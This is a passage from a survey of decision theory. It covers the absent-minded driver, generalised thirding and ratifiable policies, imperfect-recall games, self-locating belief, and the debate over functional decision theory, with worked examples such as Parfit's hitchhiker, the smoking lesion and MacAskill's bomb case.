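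If the driver can't randomise, his best plan is to drive on at every exit, which is worth 1. But when he reaches an exit, he knows that this plan would take him past both, and he may think he is equally likely to be at either one. Leaving the motorway now then seems to be worth 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 4 = 2, so he wants to abandon the plan. Battigalli (1997) stresses that this is odd because the driver's preferences over outcomes have not changed.

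Randomising removes the difficulty. If the driver continues with probability p at each exit, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p². The policy is then worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

Now let the driver reach an exit, expecting to continue with probability 2/3. He is sure to see the first exit and sees the second with probability 2/3, so generalised thirding puts him at the first with probability 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5. If he is there, continuing takes him to the second exit, where his policy is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2, while leaving is worth 0. If he is at the second exit, continuing gets him 1 and leaving gets him 4. The causal advantage of continuing is therefore

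0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.

He has no reason to deviate, and no other value of p has this property.

Halfing does not give the same answer. Under his policy, the driver leaves at the first exit with probability 1/3 and reaches the second with probability 2/3. A halfer splits that 2/3 equally between the two exits, so he gives 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 to being at the first. Continuing gains 2 at the first exit and loses 3 at the second, so it looks better than exiting by 2/3 × 2 − 1/3 × 3 = 1/3. A causal halfer settles only when p, his probability of continuing, reaches about 0.74, and his policy is then worth 1.32 instead of 1.33. This small loss comes entirely from the probabilities he assigns to the exits.

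### Why the best policy is stable

Piccione and Rubinstein proved that this result does not depend on the driver's particular payoffs. A policy is stable (philosophers say "ratifiable") if an agent that expects to follow it everywhere, and considers only the causal effects of its present act, sees no advantage in acting otherwise. Whenever the only logical links are between exact copies, the policy with the highest ex ante value is stable for a CDT agent that uses generalised thirding.

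The reason lies in what happens when an agent changes its policy very slightly. The change in ex ante value is a sum over the places where the agent acts, and each place contributes its expected number of visits times the causal gain from acting differently there. Cases in which the agent deviates at two places at once are too rare to matter. For the driver, the rate of change is

4 − 6p = 1 × (4 − 3p) + p × (−3),

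with the first exit contributing the first term and the second exit the other. Generalised thirding weights each place by its expected number of visits, so the causal calculation has the same sign as this sum. At the best policy no small change can help, so no deviation looks attractive from the inside either.

Bad policies can also pass this test. Suppose two copies in identical rooms can each press a button. If both press, they share a prize worth 10. If only one presses, they pay a penalty of 1, and if neither does, nothing happens. Pressing with probability p is worth 10p² − 2p(1 − p) = 12p² − 2p, so the best policy is always to press. But never pressing is also stable, because a copy that expects the other not to press would only bring the penalty by pressing. Pressing with probability 1/12 is stable too, and it is the worst policy. CDT with the right self-locating beliefs therefore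 permits the best policy without requiring it. An agent that reasons this way still needs a way to choose among the stable policies, and the obvious way is to compare their ex ante values.

### Predictors and twins that are not copies

Cooper and colleagues ask how far the approach extends beyond exact copies. In their model, the agent chooses a policy, and some other things in the world, its "dependants", have policies that are functions of the agent's policy. Exact copies are the special case in which this function leaves the policy unchanged. For the predictor who is right three times in four, the function gives the probability of a full box as 1/4 + p/2, where p is the probability that the agent one-boxes.

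Even if a dependant runs no simulation, the agent may be able to treat it as though it did. Cooper and colleagues show that this is possible exactly when the dependence function can be written as a polynomial with no negative coefficients. A dependant with such a function behaves as if it drew a fixed number of independent choices from the agent's policy and acted on the results.

Their main example is the twins Dorothea and Theodora. In the full version, Theodora takes a drug like Beauty's, faces the prisoner's dilemma twice, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea's payoffs are the same as in the dilemma between copies. The dependence function, F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³, is also the same as before, but it now applies to each of Theodora's two choices.

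This would happen if Theodora simulated Dorothea three times at each waking, then with probability 5/6 took the action that most of the simulations chose, and otherwise took the other action. There would be six simulations across the two wakings and one real Dorothea, so generalised thirding gives Dorothea a probability of 6/7 of being a simulation and 1/7 of being the real one.

A simulated Dorothea makes a difference only if the other two simulations split, which has probability 2p(1 − p). Her cooperation then raises Theodora's probability of cooperating at that waking from 1/6 to 5/6. This helps only if Theodora also cooperates at the other waking, which has probability F(p), and in that case it is worth 3. If Dorothea is herself, cooperating costs her 2. The net advantage of cooperating is

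6/7 × 4F(p)p(1 − p) − 1/7 × 2.

It is zero when p is about 0.36 and again when p is about 0.88. At p = 0 it is negative, so never cooperating is also stable. The ex ante value of a policy is 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)², which gives:

| Stable policy | Probability that Theodora cooperates at one waking | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0 | 0.17 | 2.08 |
| p ≈ 0.36 | 0.36 | 1.68 |
| p ≈ 0.88 | 0.81 | 2.19 |

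The list includes both the best and the worst of all policies. Always cooperating is worth 2.08 and is not stable, because one dissenting simulation could never change a unanimous majority.

Some dependence functions are not polynomials. In a second version, Dorothea takes a drug that makes her choose at random with probability 0.2, and Theodora cooperates each time with probability √(0.8p + 0.1). No fixed number of simulations reproduces a square root. But stability depends only on small changes in policy, so Dorothea only needs to match the function near the policy she expects to follow. Cooper and colleagues show that she can do this whenever the function is differentiable, meaning roughly that it has a definite slope everywhere.

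They call the resulting rule "generalised generalised thirding". It multiplies each dependant's expected number of appearances by a weight that reflects how strongly its policy responds to the agent's. In the second version, Dorothea can use a weight of 0.8 for herself and 2 for each of Theodora's two wakings, so her probability of being Dorothea is 0.8/4.8 = 1/6. If she is Dorothea, cooperating loses her 2. If she is Theodora, cooperating raises the probability that Theodora cooperates both times by 0.2, which is worth 0.6. Her expected gain from cooperating is 5/6 × 0.6 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6, so she cooperates, as the best policy requires.

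These numbers are hard to interpret as ordinary beliefs. The same decision problem allows infinitely many sets of weights. For example, if Theodora ran a fourth simulation at each waking in the first version and ignored the result, Dorothea's probability of being herself would fall from 1/7 to 1/9, but the same policies would be stable. Moreover, Theodora runs no simulations in the original story. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything that behaves as it does, whatever it is made of. A critic can answer that Dorothea has excellent evidence that she is Dorothea, and that the 6/7 probability of being something else is only a measure of how far her policy's influence extends.

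### Where no self-locating belief will do

The approach fails when the agent's situation depends discontinuously on its policy. Cooper and colleagues describe an agent with a bottle of wine. The day before, a demon predicted whether the agent's probability of drinking it would be above zero, and poisoned the wine if so. Drinking good wine is worth 1, drinking poisoned wine is worth −100, and not drinking is worth 0, so the best policy is never to drink.

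Suppose the agent expects to follow that policy. If it is the one holding the bottle, the wine is safe and drinking gains 1. If it is somehow the demon's prediction, its choice makes no difference, because the agent will not drink anyway. Drinking is better in the first case and no worse in the second, so a causal agent drinks.

Cooper and colleagues prove that no rule for self-locating belief makes the best policy stable if the agent's beliefs meet two conditions. First, the agent must give some probability to being any exact copy of itself that exists, and believe that its own act makes the copy more likely to act the same way. Second, it must give no probability to situations that its own policy rules out. An agent could refrain if it believed the wine might be poisoned, but the second condition excludes that belief because the agent knows that, given its policy, the wine is not poisoned.

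No such problem arises if the predictor can only sample the agent's choices. If the demon runs 1,000 simulations and poisons the wine when any of them drinks, the best policy is to drink with a probability of about one in 200,000, and that policy is stable. The impossible case requires a demon who can distinguish zero from any positive probability, however small, perhaps by reading the agent's program.

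Copies must also be able to randomise independently. In another example, an agent may pay 1 dollar to take one of two boxes, and a predictor who has simulated the agent puts 3 dollars in the box that the simulation did not take. If the simulation takes neither, the predictor chooses a box at random. When the agent and the simulation toss separate coins to pick a box, the agent gains 50 cents on average. When their coins always agree, the agent never finds the money and should take neither box. But a causal agent holds the simulation's choice fixed, so it always believes that some box has at least an even chance of containing the 3 dollars, and it pays.

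### The evidential counterpart

Oesterheld and Conitzer proved a companion result for EDT in *Can de se choice be ex ante reasonable in games of imperfect recall?* (2022). The best policy can also be stable for an evidential agent, provided that the agent uses "generalised double halving". This rule rules out worlds where the agent's present evidence never occurs and rescales the prior probabilities of the rest, regardless of how often the evidence occurs in each.

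*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) distinguishes the two tests. A causal agent considers whether to act differently on this occasion while its actions on all other occasions stay as planned, including occasions it can't distinguish from this one. An evidential agent assumes that any change applies on all the indistinguishable occasions, but holds fixed what it does when it has different evidence.

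The evidential test is stricter. The driver is certain to reach an exit, so double halving leaves the probabilities of his possible journeys unchanged, and he assigns a policy q the value 4q − 3q², as he did before setting out. In the button game, an evidential agent assigns q the value 12q² − 2q and so always presses, which rules out the bad policies.

An evidential driver does worse with generalised thirding. If he expects to continue with probability p and considers switching to q, he values the switch at [(4q − 3q²) + p(4 − 3q)]/(1 + p). The only probability he would not want to change is p = 4/9, which has an expected payoff of 1.19.

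Bad policies become stable again if the two copies see different things. For example, if one is in a white room and the other in a black one, never pressing is stable, because the theorem's evidential agent changes its policy for one room at a time. The agent could avoid this by treating its choice in one room as evidence about its choice in the other, but it would then be exposed to Conitzer's Dutch book. The combination of EDT and double halving is therefore safe only for agents that ignore some of the evidence their choices provide.

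### Games with forgetful players

Computer scientists and economists treat these problems as games of "imperfect recall", in which a player may forget what she knew or did. Wrong beliefs about one's location are only one source of trouble in such games. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (2016) gives an example in which a player never confuses two points on the same path, yet choosing the best action at each point does not lead to the best plan. The two approaches give the same result in a restricted class of games, roughly those in which a player forgets only her own earlier moves.

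Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, extended Piccione and Rubinstein's approach to several players and proved that every finite game has at least one combination of policies that is stable in their sense. Such a combination need not be good for any player. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) proves that, for any fraction, however small, there is a two-player game where giving one player perfect memory leaves both players, in the only causal equilibrium, with at most that fraction of what they had before. Good's theorem on free information does not carry over to games like these, because other players respond to what the player with perfect memory will now do.

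Researchers also disagree about which standpoint should come first. Halpern and Pass, in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, interpret their solution as a strategy that players choose and commit to before the game begins. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) argues that this ex ante standpoint suits AI agents and teams better than beliefs about one's present location. Such an agent may control only its present action, but it should judge that action by its effect on the value of the whole game. The paper adds, as a technical reason, that if a policy never leads to some situation, the agent has no well-defined beliefs about where it would be if it found itself there, whereas the ex ante value remains defined. Putting the ex ante standpoint first keeps the mathematics of the position but gives up its original aim of justifying good policies by what an agent believes when it acts.

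### Whether conditionalisation covers self-locating evidence

The theorem for CDT needs generalised thirding, and thirding is not obviously a form of conditionalisation. On Sunday, Beauty assigns heads a probability of 1/2. When she wakes on Monday, she assigns it 1/3 if she is a thirder. She knew she would wake, so something other than surprising news must account for the change.

In one of the three situations Bradley distinguishes, people simply keep track of where they are, as the professor with the noon meeting must do. Conditionalisation can't describe this kind of change, which Bradley calls "belief mutation". Bradley argues that it should never alter a belief about what the world is like. A passenger at the start of a rollercoaster ride can see that she will soon be at the top of the loop. When she gets there she learns "I am now at the top", but that gives her no reason to revise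 her opinion about anything else. Bradley thinks Beauty's waking is like this, and that she should therefore keep her credence in heads at 1/2.

When people are instead unsure where they are and then find out, Bradley applies conditionalisation in the usual way, so Beauty's credence in heads becomes 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday. In the remaining situation, which matters most for copies, an agent splits into two or more successors and one of them then learns something new. Bradley argues that the agent had no way to express before the split what that successor now knows, so it had no prior probability for the evidence and conditionalisation cannot be applied. He concludes that these cases require a new method of updating.

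Milano (2018), in *De Se Beliefs and Centred Uncertainty*, is more optimistic. She defines probabilities over pairs of a world and a location within it, and proposes a way to extend conditionalisation to them. She argues that her solution to Sleeping Beauty satisfies the standard Bayesian principles and is immune to Dutch books. But she has to give up a widely held principle, built into generalised thirding, that an agent should divide its confidence evenly among locations in the same world that its evidence does not distinguish.

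So an agent that wants to keep CDT and also follow the best policy has to be a thirder and reject Bradley's claim that merely keeping track of one's location never changes one's beliefs about the world.

### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, argues that an agent should sometimes keep a belief that its present evidence no longer supports. Suppose that on Monday you begin to build a duplicate of your brain in a vat, and on Friday you switch it on. The duplicate has the same experiences and apparent memories as you. Your evidence on Friday seems to fit both locations equally well, so if belief should match evidence, you should assign a probability of about 1/2 to being the brain in the vat. Schwarz thinks you should remain confident that you are not, because on Monday you were sure you were an ordinary person, and nothing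 has happened since that you would have counted on Monday as a reason for doubt.

He adds that becoming unsure would predictably make your beliefs less accurate and expose you to a simple Dutch book. Suppose you build a duplicate of your whole body. On Monday a bookie charges you 0.90 for a ticket that pays 1 if you once went to school. On Saturday you are unsure whether you are the duplicate, so you sell the ticket back for 0.60, losing 0.30.

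People could also use the uncertainty to give themselves comforting beliefs. Someone afraid that a lump in her neck is cancer could have 100 copies of herself made, each with a harmless cyst, and then conclude that she is probably one of them.

A defender of thirding can reply to the Dutch book. Selling back the ticket amounts to paying 0.40 for a bet that returns 1 if you never went to school. If the bookie makes the duplicate the same offer and both accept, the duplicate gains 0.60 and the original loses 0.40, so together they gain 0.20. If both care only about the original's money, neither has a reason to sell, because the duplicate's choice doesn't affect that money. The trade looks fair only to someone who cares about the wealth of whichever person she turns out to be. Schwarz sees nothing incoherent in that goal, but the theorem about CDT and thirding assumes that all copies share one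 utility function, so it doesn't cover copies that each want money for themselves.

The answer to another of Schwarz's cases depends on the same issue. You and your friend Pedro fall asleep, and an experimenter tosses a coin with a 99 per cent chance of heads. On heads, a machine turns Pedro into 99 copies and leaves you alone. On tails, it turns you into 99 copies and leaves him alone. You wake as yourself or as one of your copies. Schwarz says you should still give heads a probability of 0.99. Generalised thirding weights heads by 0.99 × 1 and tails by 0.01 × 99, so it gives heads a probability of 1/2.

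Suppose each person who wakes with your memories can pay 0.90 for a bet that returns 1 on heads. If all your copies pool their money, buying is worth 0.99 × 0.10 − 0.01 × 99 × 0.90 = −0.79, and the thirder is right to refuse. If each copy keeps its own money and you care beforehand only about how a typical copy will fare, buying is worth 0.99 × 0.10 − 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.09, and betting at Schwarz's odds does better.

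Time-slice theorists such as Hedden would object that a person's earlier beliefs can't bind her now, especially if she can no longer consult them. Schwarz answers that updating rules govern how a mind changes and don't require anyone to look up her old opinions and adopt them. He imagines a creature made of one-second segments of many rational people. Each segment is coherent, but he thinks nobody would regard the whole as a rational agent.

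If Schwarz is right, his principle undermines the simplest argument for one-boxing on causal grounds. An agent enters the predictor's laboratory confident that it is real, and knows that the predictor will then simulate it. This case has the same structure as the brain-in-a-vat case, so by his principle the agent should still be confident that it is real when it sees the boxes. A causal agent with that confidence takes both boxes. Its simulation has the same apparent memories and updates in the same way, so it also takes both, and the agent therefore finds the opaque box empty.

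## The view that the agent should update but choose the algorithm's output

An agent can be confident that it is the real one, not a predictor's simulation, and still recognize that both run the same program. Several theorists conclude that such an agent does not need unusual beliefs about who it is, and should instead choose as if it were deciding what its program outputs everywhere it runs.

### From superrationality to timeless decision theory

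The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued for an early version of this idea, which he called "superrationality", in his 1983 *Scientific American* columns. If a problem looks the same to every player, he reasoned, it has one correct answer, and rational players will all find it. Each player can therefore ignore outcomes in which players act differently and ask only which choice is best if everyone makes it. In a prisoner's dilemma, that choice is cooperation. When Hofstadter tried the game on twenty friends, fourteen defected. His argument applies only to players who reason alike, and it doesn't specify how alike they have to be.

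Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (2010) relies on shared computation instead of shared rationality. The agent thinks of itself as carrying out an abstract computation, and chooses as if it were determining the result for every person, machine or simulation that carries out the same one. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, repeat one of his arguments. If an agent who follows causal decision theory could bind herself in advance to take one box in Newcomb's problem, she would gladly do so. But she would refuse to bind herself not to smoke in a world where smoking is harmless and a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. The two problems must therefore differ in a way that matters to choice, although philosophers had usually treated them as alike.

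FDT grew out of this work. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, later defended it in the *Journal of Philosophy*.

### How FDT evaluates a choice

Two working calculators will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, even if they have different designs and sit on opposite sides of the universe. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this logical link by saying that both displays "subjunctively depend" on the same function. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours have no such link, because replacing one with a green calculator would leave the other pink.

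FDT represents these links in a graph, where nodes stand for variables and arrows show what depends on what. A causal agent evaluates an act by setting the node for its own physical act. An agent that follows FDT has a further node for the output of its decision function, and proceeds as follows:

1. It draws arrows from that node to its own act, to the act of each copy, and to any prediction that depends on what the function returns.
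2. It sets the node to one of the available acts.
3. It recomputes everything the arrows lead to and leaves everything else alone.
4. It calculates the expected utility of the result, repeats the exercise for each other act, and picks the best.

In symbols, the agent chooses the act a that maximises

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)),

where P is its probability function, G is the graph, x is what it has observed and V is the utility of the outcome. The "do" marks a variable that the agent sets by hand. The corresponding formula for CDT is E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x).

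The FDT formula refers to itself, since the graph includes a node for the result of the calculation the agent is doing. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this harmless. The graph can include this node without the agent knowing its value, and a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows how a program can contain an accurate description of itself.

In the prisoner's dilemma between copies, an FDT agent cooperates. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99 times in 100, it values one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $11,000. EDT gives the same figures in both cases, so telling the two theories apart requires other problems.

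### Parfit's hitchhiker

Yudkowsky and Soares assign numbers to the case of the driver who rescues a stranded traveller only if she predicts that he will pay her in the city. She asks for $1,000. She can't enforce the payment, but she detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy. For the traveller, being left to die is as bad as losing $1,000,000.

Once he is in the city, a causal agent gains nothing by paying. An evidential agent doesn't pay either, because he already knows he is safe, and paying would only be evidence that he is $1,000 poorer. Neither can honestly promise to pay, so the driver almost always leaves them behind.

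A traveller who follows FDT sets the output of his decision function for the situation of having reached the city. The driver's judgement of him depends on that output, so the two settings are worth

- pay: 0.99 × (−1,000) + 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −10,990
- refuse: 0.99 × (−1,000,000) + 0.01 × 0 = −990,000

He therefore pays, and the driver, who can tell that he will, usually rescues him.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this problem has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where FDT agents leave the thousand dollars. Many people would pay the driver but take both boxes, and Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the difference to how the stories are told. They add that an agent needs no commitment device if it acts as it would have bound itself to act.

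### The smoking lesion

FDT and EDT disagree when a correlation does not come from a shared computation. In the smoking lesion problem, which Skyrms published in 1980, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99 per cent of those who have it a fatal lung cancer. Of people without the lesion, 1 per cent get the cancer, and smoking has no effect on anyone's risk of getting it. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000.

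Suppose people smoke if and only if they have the lesion. An evidential agent then values refraining at 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 dollars and smoking at 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 11,000, so it refrains. These are the figures from Newcomb's problem. A causal agent smokes, because refraining can't remove a lesion. An FDT agent also smokes, because the lesion doesn't depend on what its decision function returns.

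A lesion can't change the output of a function whose inputs are fixed, so in their graph Yudkowsky and Soares let the lesion change one of the inputs, the agent's utility function. They assume that the agent can't tell which utility function she has. If she has the lesion with probability p, the output she is setting controls her act only with that probability. Setting it to "smoke" gains her an expected p × 1,000 dollars and doesn't change her risk of cancer.

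They then advise philosophers to abandon the example. Agents are rarely so ignorant of their own desires, and in a population of evidential agents nobody would smoke, so there would be no correlation between smoking and the lesion. Evidential theorists can also reply with the "tickle defence". If the lesion causes smoking by causing a craving, an agent who has noticed her craving learns nothing more about the lesion from her smoking.

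Both FDT papers give another case, in which the tickle defence doesn't help. A homeowner hears a rumour that she has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor who never errs finds out whether the rumour is true. He sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if either she has no termites and would pay on receiving it, or she has termites and wouldn't pay. The letter explains all this. An evidential agent who receives it pays, because paying is conclusive evidence that she has no termites. But whether she has termites doesn't depend on anything she computes. An agent who would pay gets the letter only when she has no termites, so she loses $1,000 without preventing any damage. If the probability of termites is p, the FDT agent calculates that refusing is better by 1,000 × (1 − p) dollars, and refuses.

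### Whether FDT updates

Both sums in the hitchhiker's calculation include his death in the desert, even though he can see that he is in the city. An agent that conditionalised on being in the city would drop that possibility. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT does not condition on observations, although people often describe it as a theory that updates. Their agent responds to an observation by changing which node it sets. One node represents what its function returns in the city, and another represents what it returns if it is still in the desert.

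In ordinary cases this has the same result as conditionalising. The philosopher William MacAskill doubted this in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He imagined someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but found on tasting them that she preferred hummus. He argued that if she judged by her prior, she would have to choose avocado. Abram Demski, who works on theories of this kind, answered that she makes a separate decision for each thing she might discover. Choosing hummus if she finds she prefers it is best even by her prior.

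A version of FDT that conditionalises must specify whether the agent conditions before or after setting his output. If the hitchhiker sets his output first and then conditions on being in the city, paying is worth −1,000 and refusing is worth 0, so he refuses, as a causal agent would. If he conditions first, he keeps what he has learned about things that don't depend on his decision function and recomputes everything that does. In that calculation refusing puts him back in the desert, so he pays. The exception is a traveller who began with less than about a 1 per cent chance of paying, because being in the city suggests to him that the driver misjudged him.

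This conditionalising version and FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares define it choose differently in games with unequal roles. Suppose a machine copies an agent, and a fair coin then makes one copy the donor and the other the recipient. The donor can pay 1 to give the recipient 10, and each cares only about its own payoff. Before the toss, a policy of giving is worth 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 10 = 4.5 to each of them. But a donor that conditions on its role would only lose 1 by giving, so it gives nothing. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* uses games in which copies receive their roles after the copying to argue that an agent that foresaw such a game would convert to updateless decision theory. The argument assumes that FDT conditions on the agent's role, which conflicts with Yudkowsky and Soares's account. An update to the post says that the argument may not apply to the version they prefer.

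That version sets a whole policy at once, which is needed when copies must act differently. Suppose one copy sees the number 1 and the other sees 2. Each names A or B, and each gets 10 if their letters differ. A copy that sets only its output for the number it sees must guess the output for the other number. If it thinks A and B are equally likely for that number, both letters look equally good, and the two copies may break the tie in the same way. An agent that sets a policy can choose "A on seeing 1, B on seeing 2" and be sure of the 10. Yudkowsky and Soares use the simpler formula because, as far as they can tell, the difference matters only in problems with several agents.

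| How the agent chooses | Hitchhiker | Donor game | Letter game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on what it observes, then sets the output for that observation | Usually pays | Gives nothing | May fail |
| Does not condition, and sets the output for what it observes | Pays | Gives | May fail |
| Does not condition, and sets a whole policy | Pays | Gives | Succeeds |

Only the kind of agent in the top row really updates before choosing its algorithm's output. The published formula describes the agent in the middle row, and the version its authors prefer describes the one in the bottom row, so both of these agents judge acts by the prior.

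### Supposing the impossible

If a decision function returns "pay" for a certain input, it does so in every possible world, just as 6288 + 1048 is 7336 in every possible world. An agent that will pay is therefore supposing something logically impossible when it asks what would happen if its function returned "refuse" for that input. The usual way to evaluate a counterfactual question is to look at the possible worlds most like ours in which the supposition is true, but here there are no such worlds.

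People imagine different things when they try to imagine an impossible world. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* lists several ways to understand the supposition that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Taken literally, the supposition implies that 0 is not equal to 0, since one can subtract the same numbers from both sides, and therefore that no number equals itself. Alternatively, addition might be a piecewise function. MacAskill says that when he imagines such a world, its laws of nature are so unlike ours that it contains no atoms and nothing of value.

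Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal and later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He points out that in a proof by contradiction, mathematicians accept whatever follows from the false supposition. Anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so by that standard, if FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would both be empty and contain a million dollars.

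A second difficulty is that the agent must remain certain of basic arithmetic while doubting one of its consequences, so the agent's revised probabilities are no longer coherent. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT satisfies a theorem by James Joyce that derives expected utility from axioms about preference, but Schwarz notes that the theorem assumes coherence.

He also asks whether supposing a different output in this problem should change the function's outputs in other problems. If it should, an agent might choose an act because of the benefits of a different act in another situation.

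Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the lack of a theory here is FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. In their examples, they avoid the problem by giving the agent a graph that already shows what depends on its output. They also consider having the agent ask what would happen if it used a different decision function. That doesn't help, because the predictor modelled the function the agent actually uses, so the agent must still suppose that this function behaved differently. They observe that mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow from unproved conjectures, even though either the conjecture or its denial is impossible.

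The comparison with mathematicians suits an agent that doesn't yet know what it will choose, but it is less helpful for one that can prove in advance what it will do. Demski notes that EDT also has trouble with programs that can prove too much about their own actions.

Schwarz suggests that the agent avoid impossible suppositions by supposing that it is the kind of agent that chooses a certain act in this problem. That supposition is possible even if it is false. This would work when a predictor has studied the agent. But it isn't clear why the supposition should change what the agent expects of a copy on the other side of the universe, whose program came from somewhere else.

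### Faring well and acting rationally

Even if someone solved the problem of impossible suppositions, Schwarz would still reject FDT. Suppose you have committed an indiscretion and can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and nothing like this will ever happen to you again. According to FDT, you should not pay, because people who wouldn't pay are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz calls this advice insane because you are already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be.

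He accepts that selfish agents might do better over a lifetime by following FDT. He thinks this matters for which agent an engineer should build, but doesn't make refusing to pay rational. When a causal agent and an FDT agent face the same choice, the causal agent does better. It loses a dollar where the FDT agent is ruined, and it gets an extra thousand dollars when both transparent boxes are full. An engineer could also get most of FDT's benefits by giving a causal agent different desires. An agent that would rather be ruined than give in will refuse to pay, and one that cares about its copy's prison sentence will cooperate.

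Yudkowsky and Soares judge the agent from the point before the threat is made. In their version of the case, the blackmailer demands $1,000 and will do $1,000,000 of damage if the agent refuses. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from nine in every 10,000 people who would refuse, an agent that always refuses loses $900 on average, while one that always pays loses $1,000. Demski adds that nobody should pose a decision problem without saying how agents come to face it, and that theories should be judged over that whole process. Schwarz prefers to compare agents across many decision problems, however those problems arose. He says he can't prove that his test is better.

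MacAskill's hardest case for FDT has the same form. You must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, now dead, simulated you and put the bomb on the left because she predicted that you would take the right box. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. Under the prior, taking the left box has a 10⁻²⁴ chance of killing you, and taking the right box is certain to cost you $100. An FDT agent therefore takes the left box, unless it thinks dying is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars. MacAskill objects that someone who knows the outcome of each act should choose the act with the better outcome.

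Demski replies that taking the left box is best given the probabilities stated in the problem. Another commenter asks whether the simulated agent saw a bomb. If it did not, seeing a bomb is a different input, so an agent of this kind can take the right box without affecting the prediction. The objection therefore works only if the simulated agent also saw a bomb.

Schwarz gives another case where the FDT agent's choice seems to gain it nothing. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the son would probably not exist. He would rather exist in misery than not at all, so FDT tells him to have children. An agent who follows causal decision theory in the same position also exists, but stays childless. Defenders can say that the policy of having children makes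 such agents likely to exist, but this requires the son to deliberate as though his existence were still in question.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in every "fair" problem, meaning one in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. They need a restriction like this. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) imagines a government that tortures everyone who accepts FDT, and a commenter replies that one can invent the same punishment for any theory. But the restriction is hard to state neutrally. Schwarz says that causal theorists will call Newcomb's problem unfair, because the payoff also depends on what is already in the box. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no formal definition of fairness.

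MacAskill would keep CDT and judge characters separately from acts, like the causalists who would cultivate a disposition to one-box. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) says the debate has reached an impasse and proposes treating FDT and similar theories as accounts of commitment. Neither proposal gives the hitchhiker in the city a new reason to pay if he hasn't already become someone who will.

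### The same algorithm and inexact copies

FDT requires a fact about which things in the world depend on the agent's decision function. MacAskill doubts that such a fact exists. He describes a foreign calculator that works like ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means the same thing abroad, the two calculators run different algorithms, but if it means the opposite, they run the same algorithm in different notation. MacAskill thinks nothing in the machines themselves determines whether they run the same algorithm, and that the same is true of an agent and its simulation.

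A defender can answer that it doesn't matter whether the algorithms are the same, because each display determines the other under either interpretation and the graph needs only that dependence. MacAskill's objection then becomes a question about which dependences count. On most accounts of computation, one physical process carries out many algorithms at once, because its states can be mapped onto theirs in many ways. If part of the American economy matched the agent's algorithm under some mapping, supposing that the algorithm had a different output would mean supposing that the economy was different too. Defenders could exclude mappings so contrived that nobody could construct them without already knowing the answer, but they would need a principled rule for this. Demski thinks these problems also affect other decision theories, and that FDT merely makes them explicit.

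Many predictors don't run anything like the agent's algorithm. MacAskill supposes that Scots tend to one-box and the English to two-box, and that the predictor looks only at nationality. FDT then recommends taking both boxes. Levinstein and Soares accept this verdict for a predictor who relies on eye colour. MacAskill objects that most real predictors would be more like these, relying on such traits, and that the intuition in favour of one-boxing never depended on how the predictor worked. But in his example, an English agent who takes one box is no more likely to find it full than one who takes both. She gives up a thousand dollars for nothing, so FDT's recommendation seems right.

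Imperfect copies are harder to analyze. Levinstein and Soares say that the choices of an agent and a decent approximation of it should still vary together, but that there is no full theory of how similar the two algorithms must be. Suppose that a twin's choice follows the agent's decision function with probability d and is otherwise independent of it. With the payoffs used for exact copies, cooperating gains 3d and loses 2, so an FDT agent cooperates if d is above 2/3.

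An evidential agent doesn't need to know d, because it counts the whole correlation. If the twin makes the same choice as the agent nine times in ten, whichever choice the agent makes, the agent's cooperation raises the probability that its twin cooperates from 0.1 to 0.9. Cooperating is then better by 3 × 0.8 − 2 = 0.4. But suppose shared reasoning accounts for only 0.5 of that 0.8 difference, and a similar upbringing accounts for the rest. An FDT agent counts only the 0.5, so it calculates 3 × 0.5 − 2 = −0.5 and defects. To choose correctly, it has to know how much of the correlation comes from shared reasoning.

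MacAskill also argues that any dividing line would be arbitrary. A physical process might both incline people to one-box and put money in the opaque box. FDT would treat this as a mere correlation and recommend two-boxing. But if the process changed little by little into a predictor who reasons about the agent, at some point a tiny physical change would have to switch the recommendation to one-boxing.

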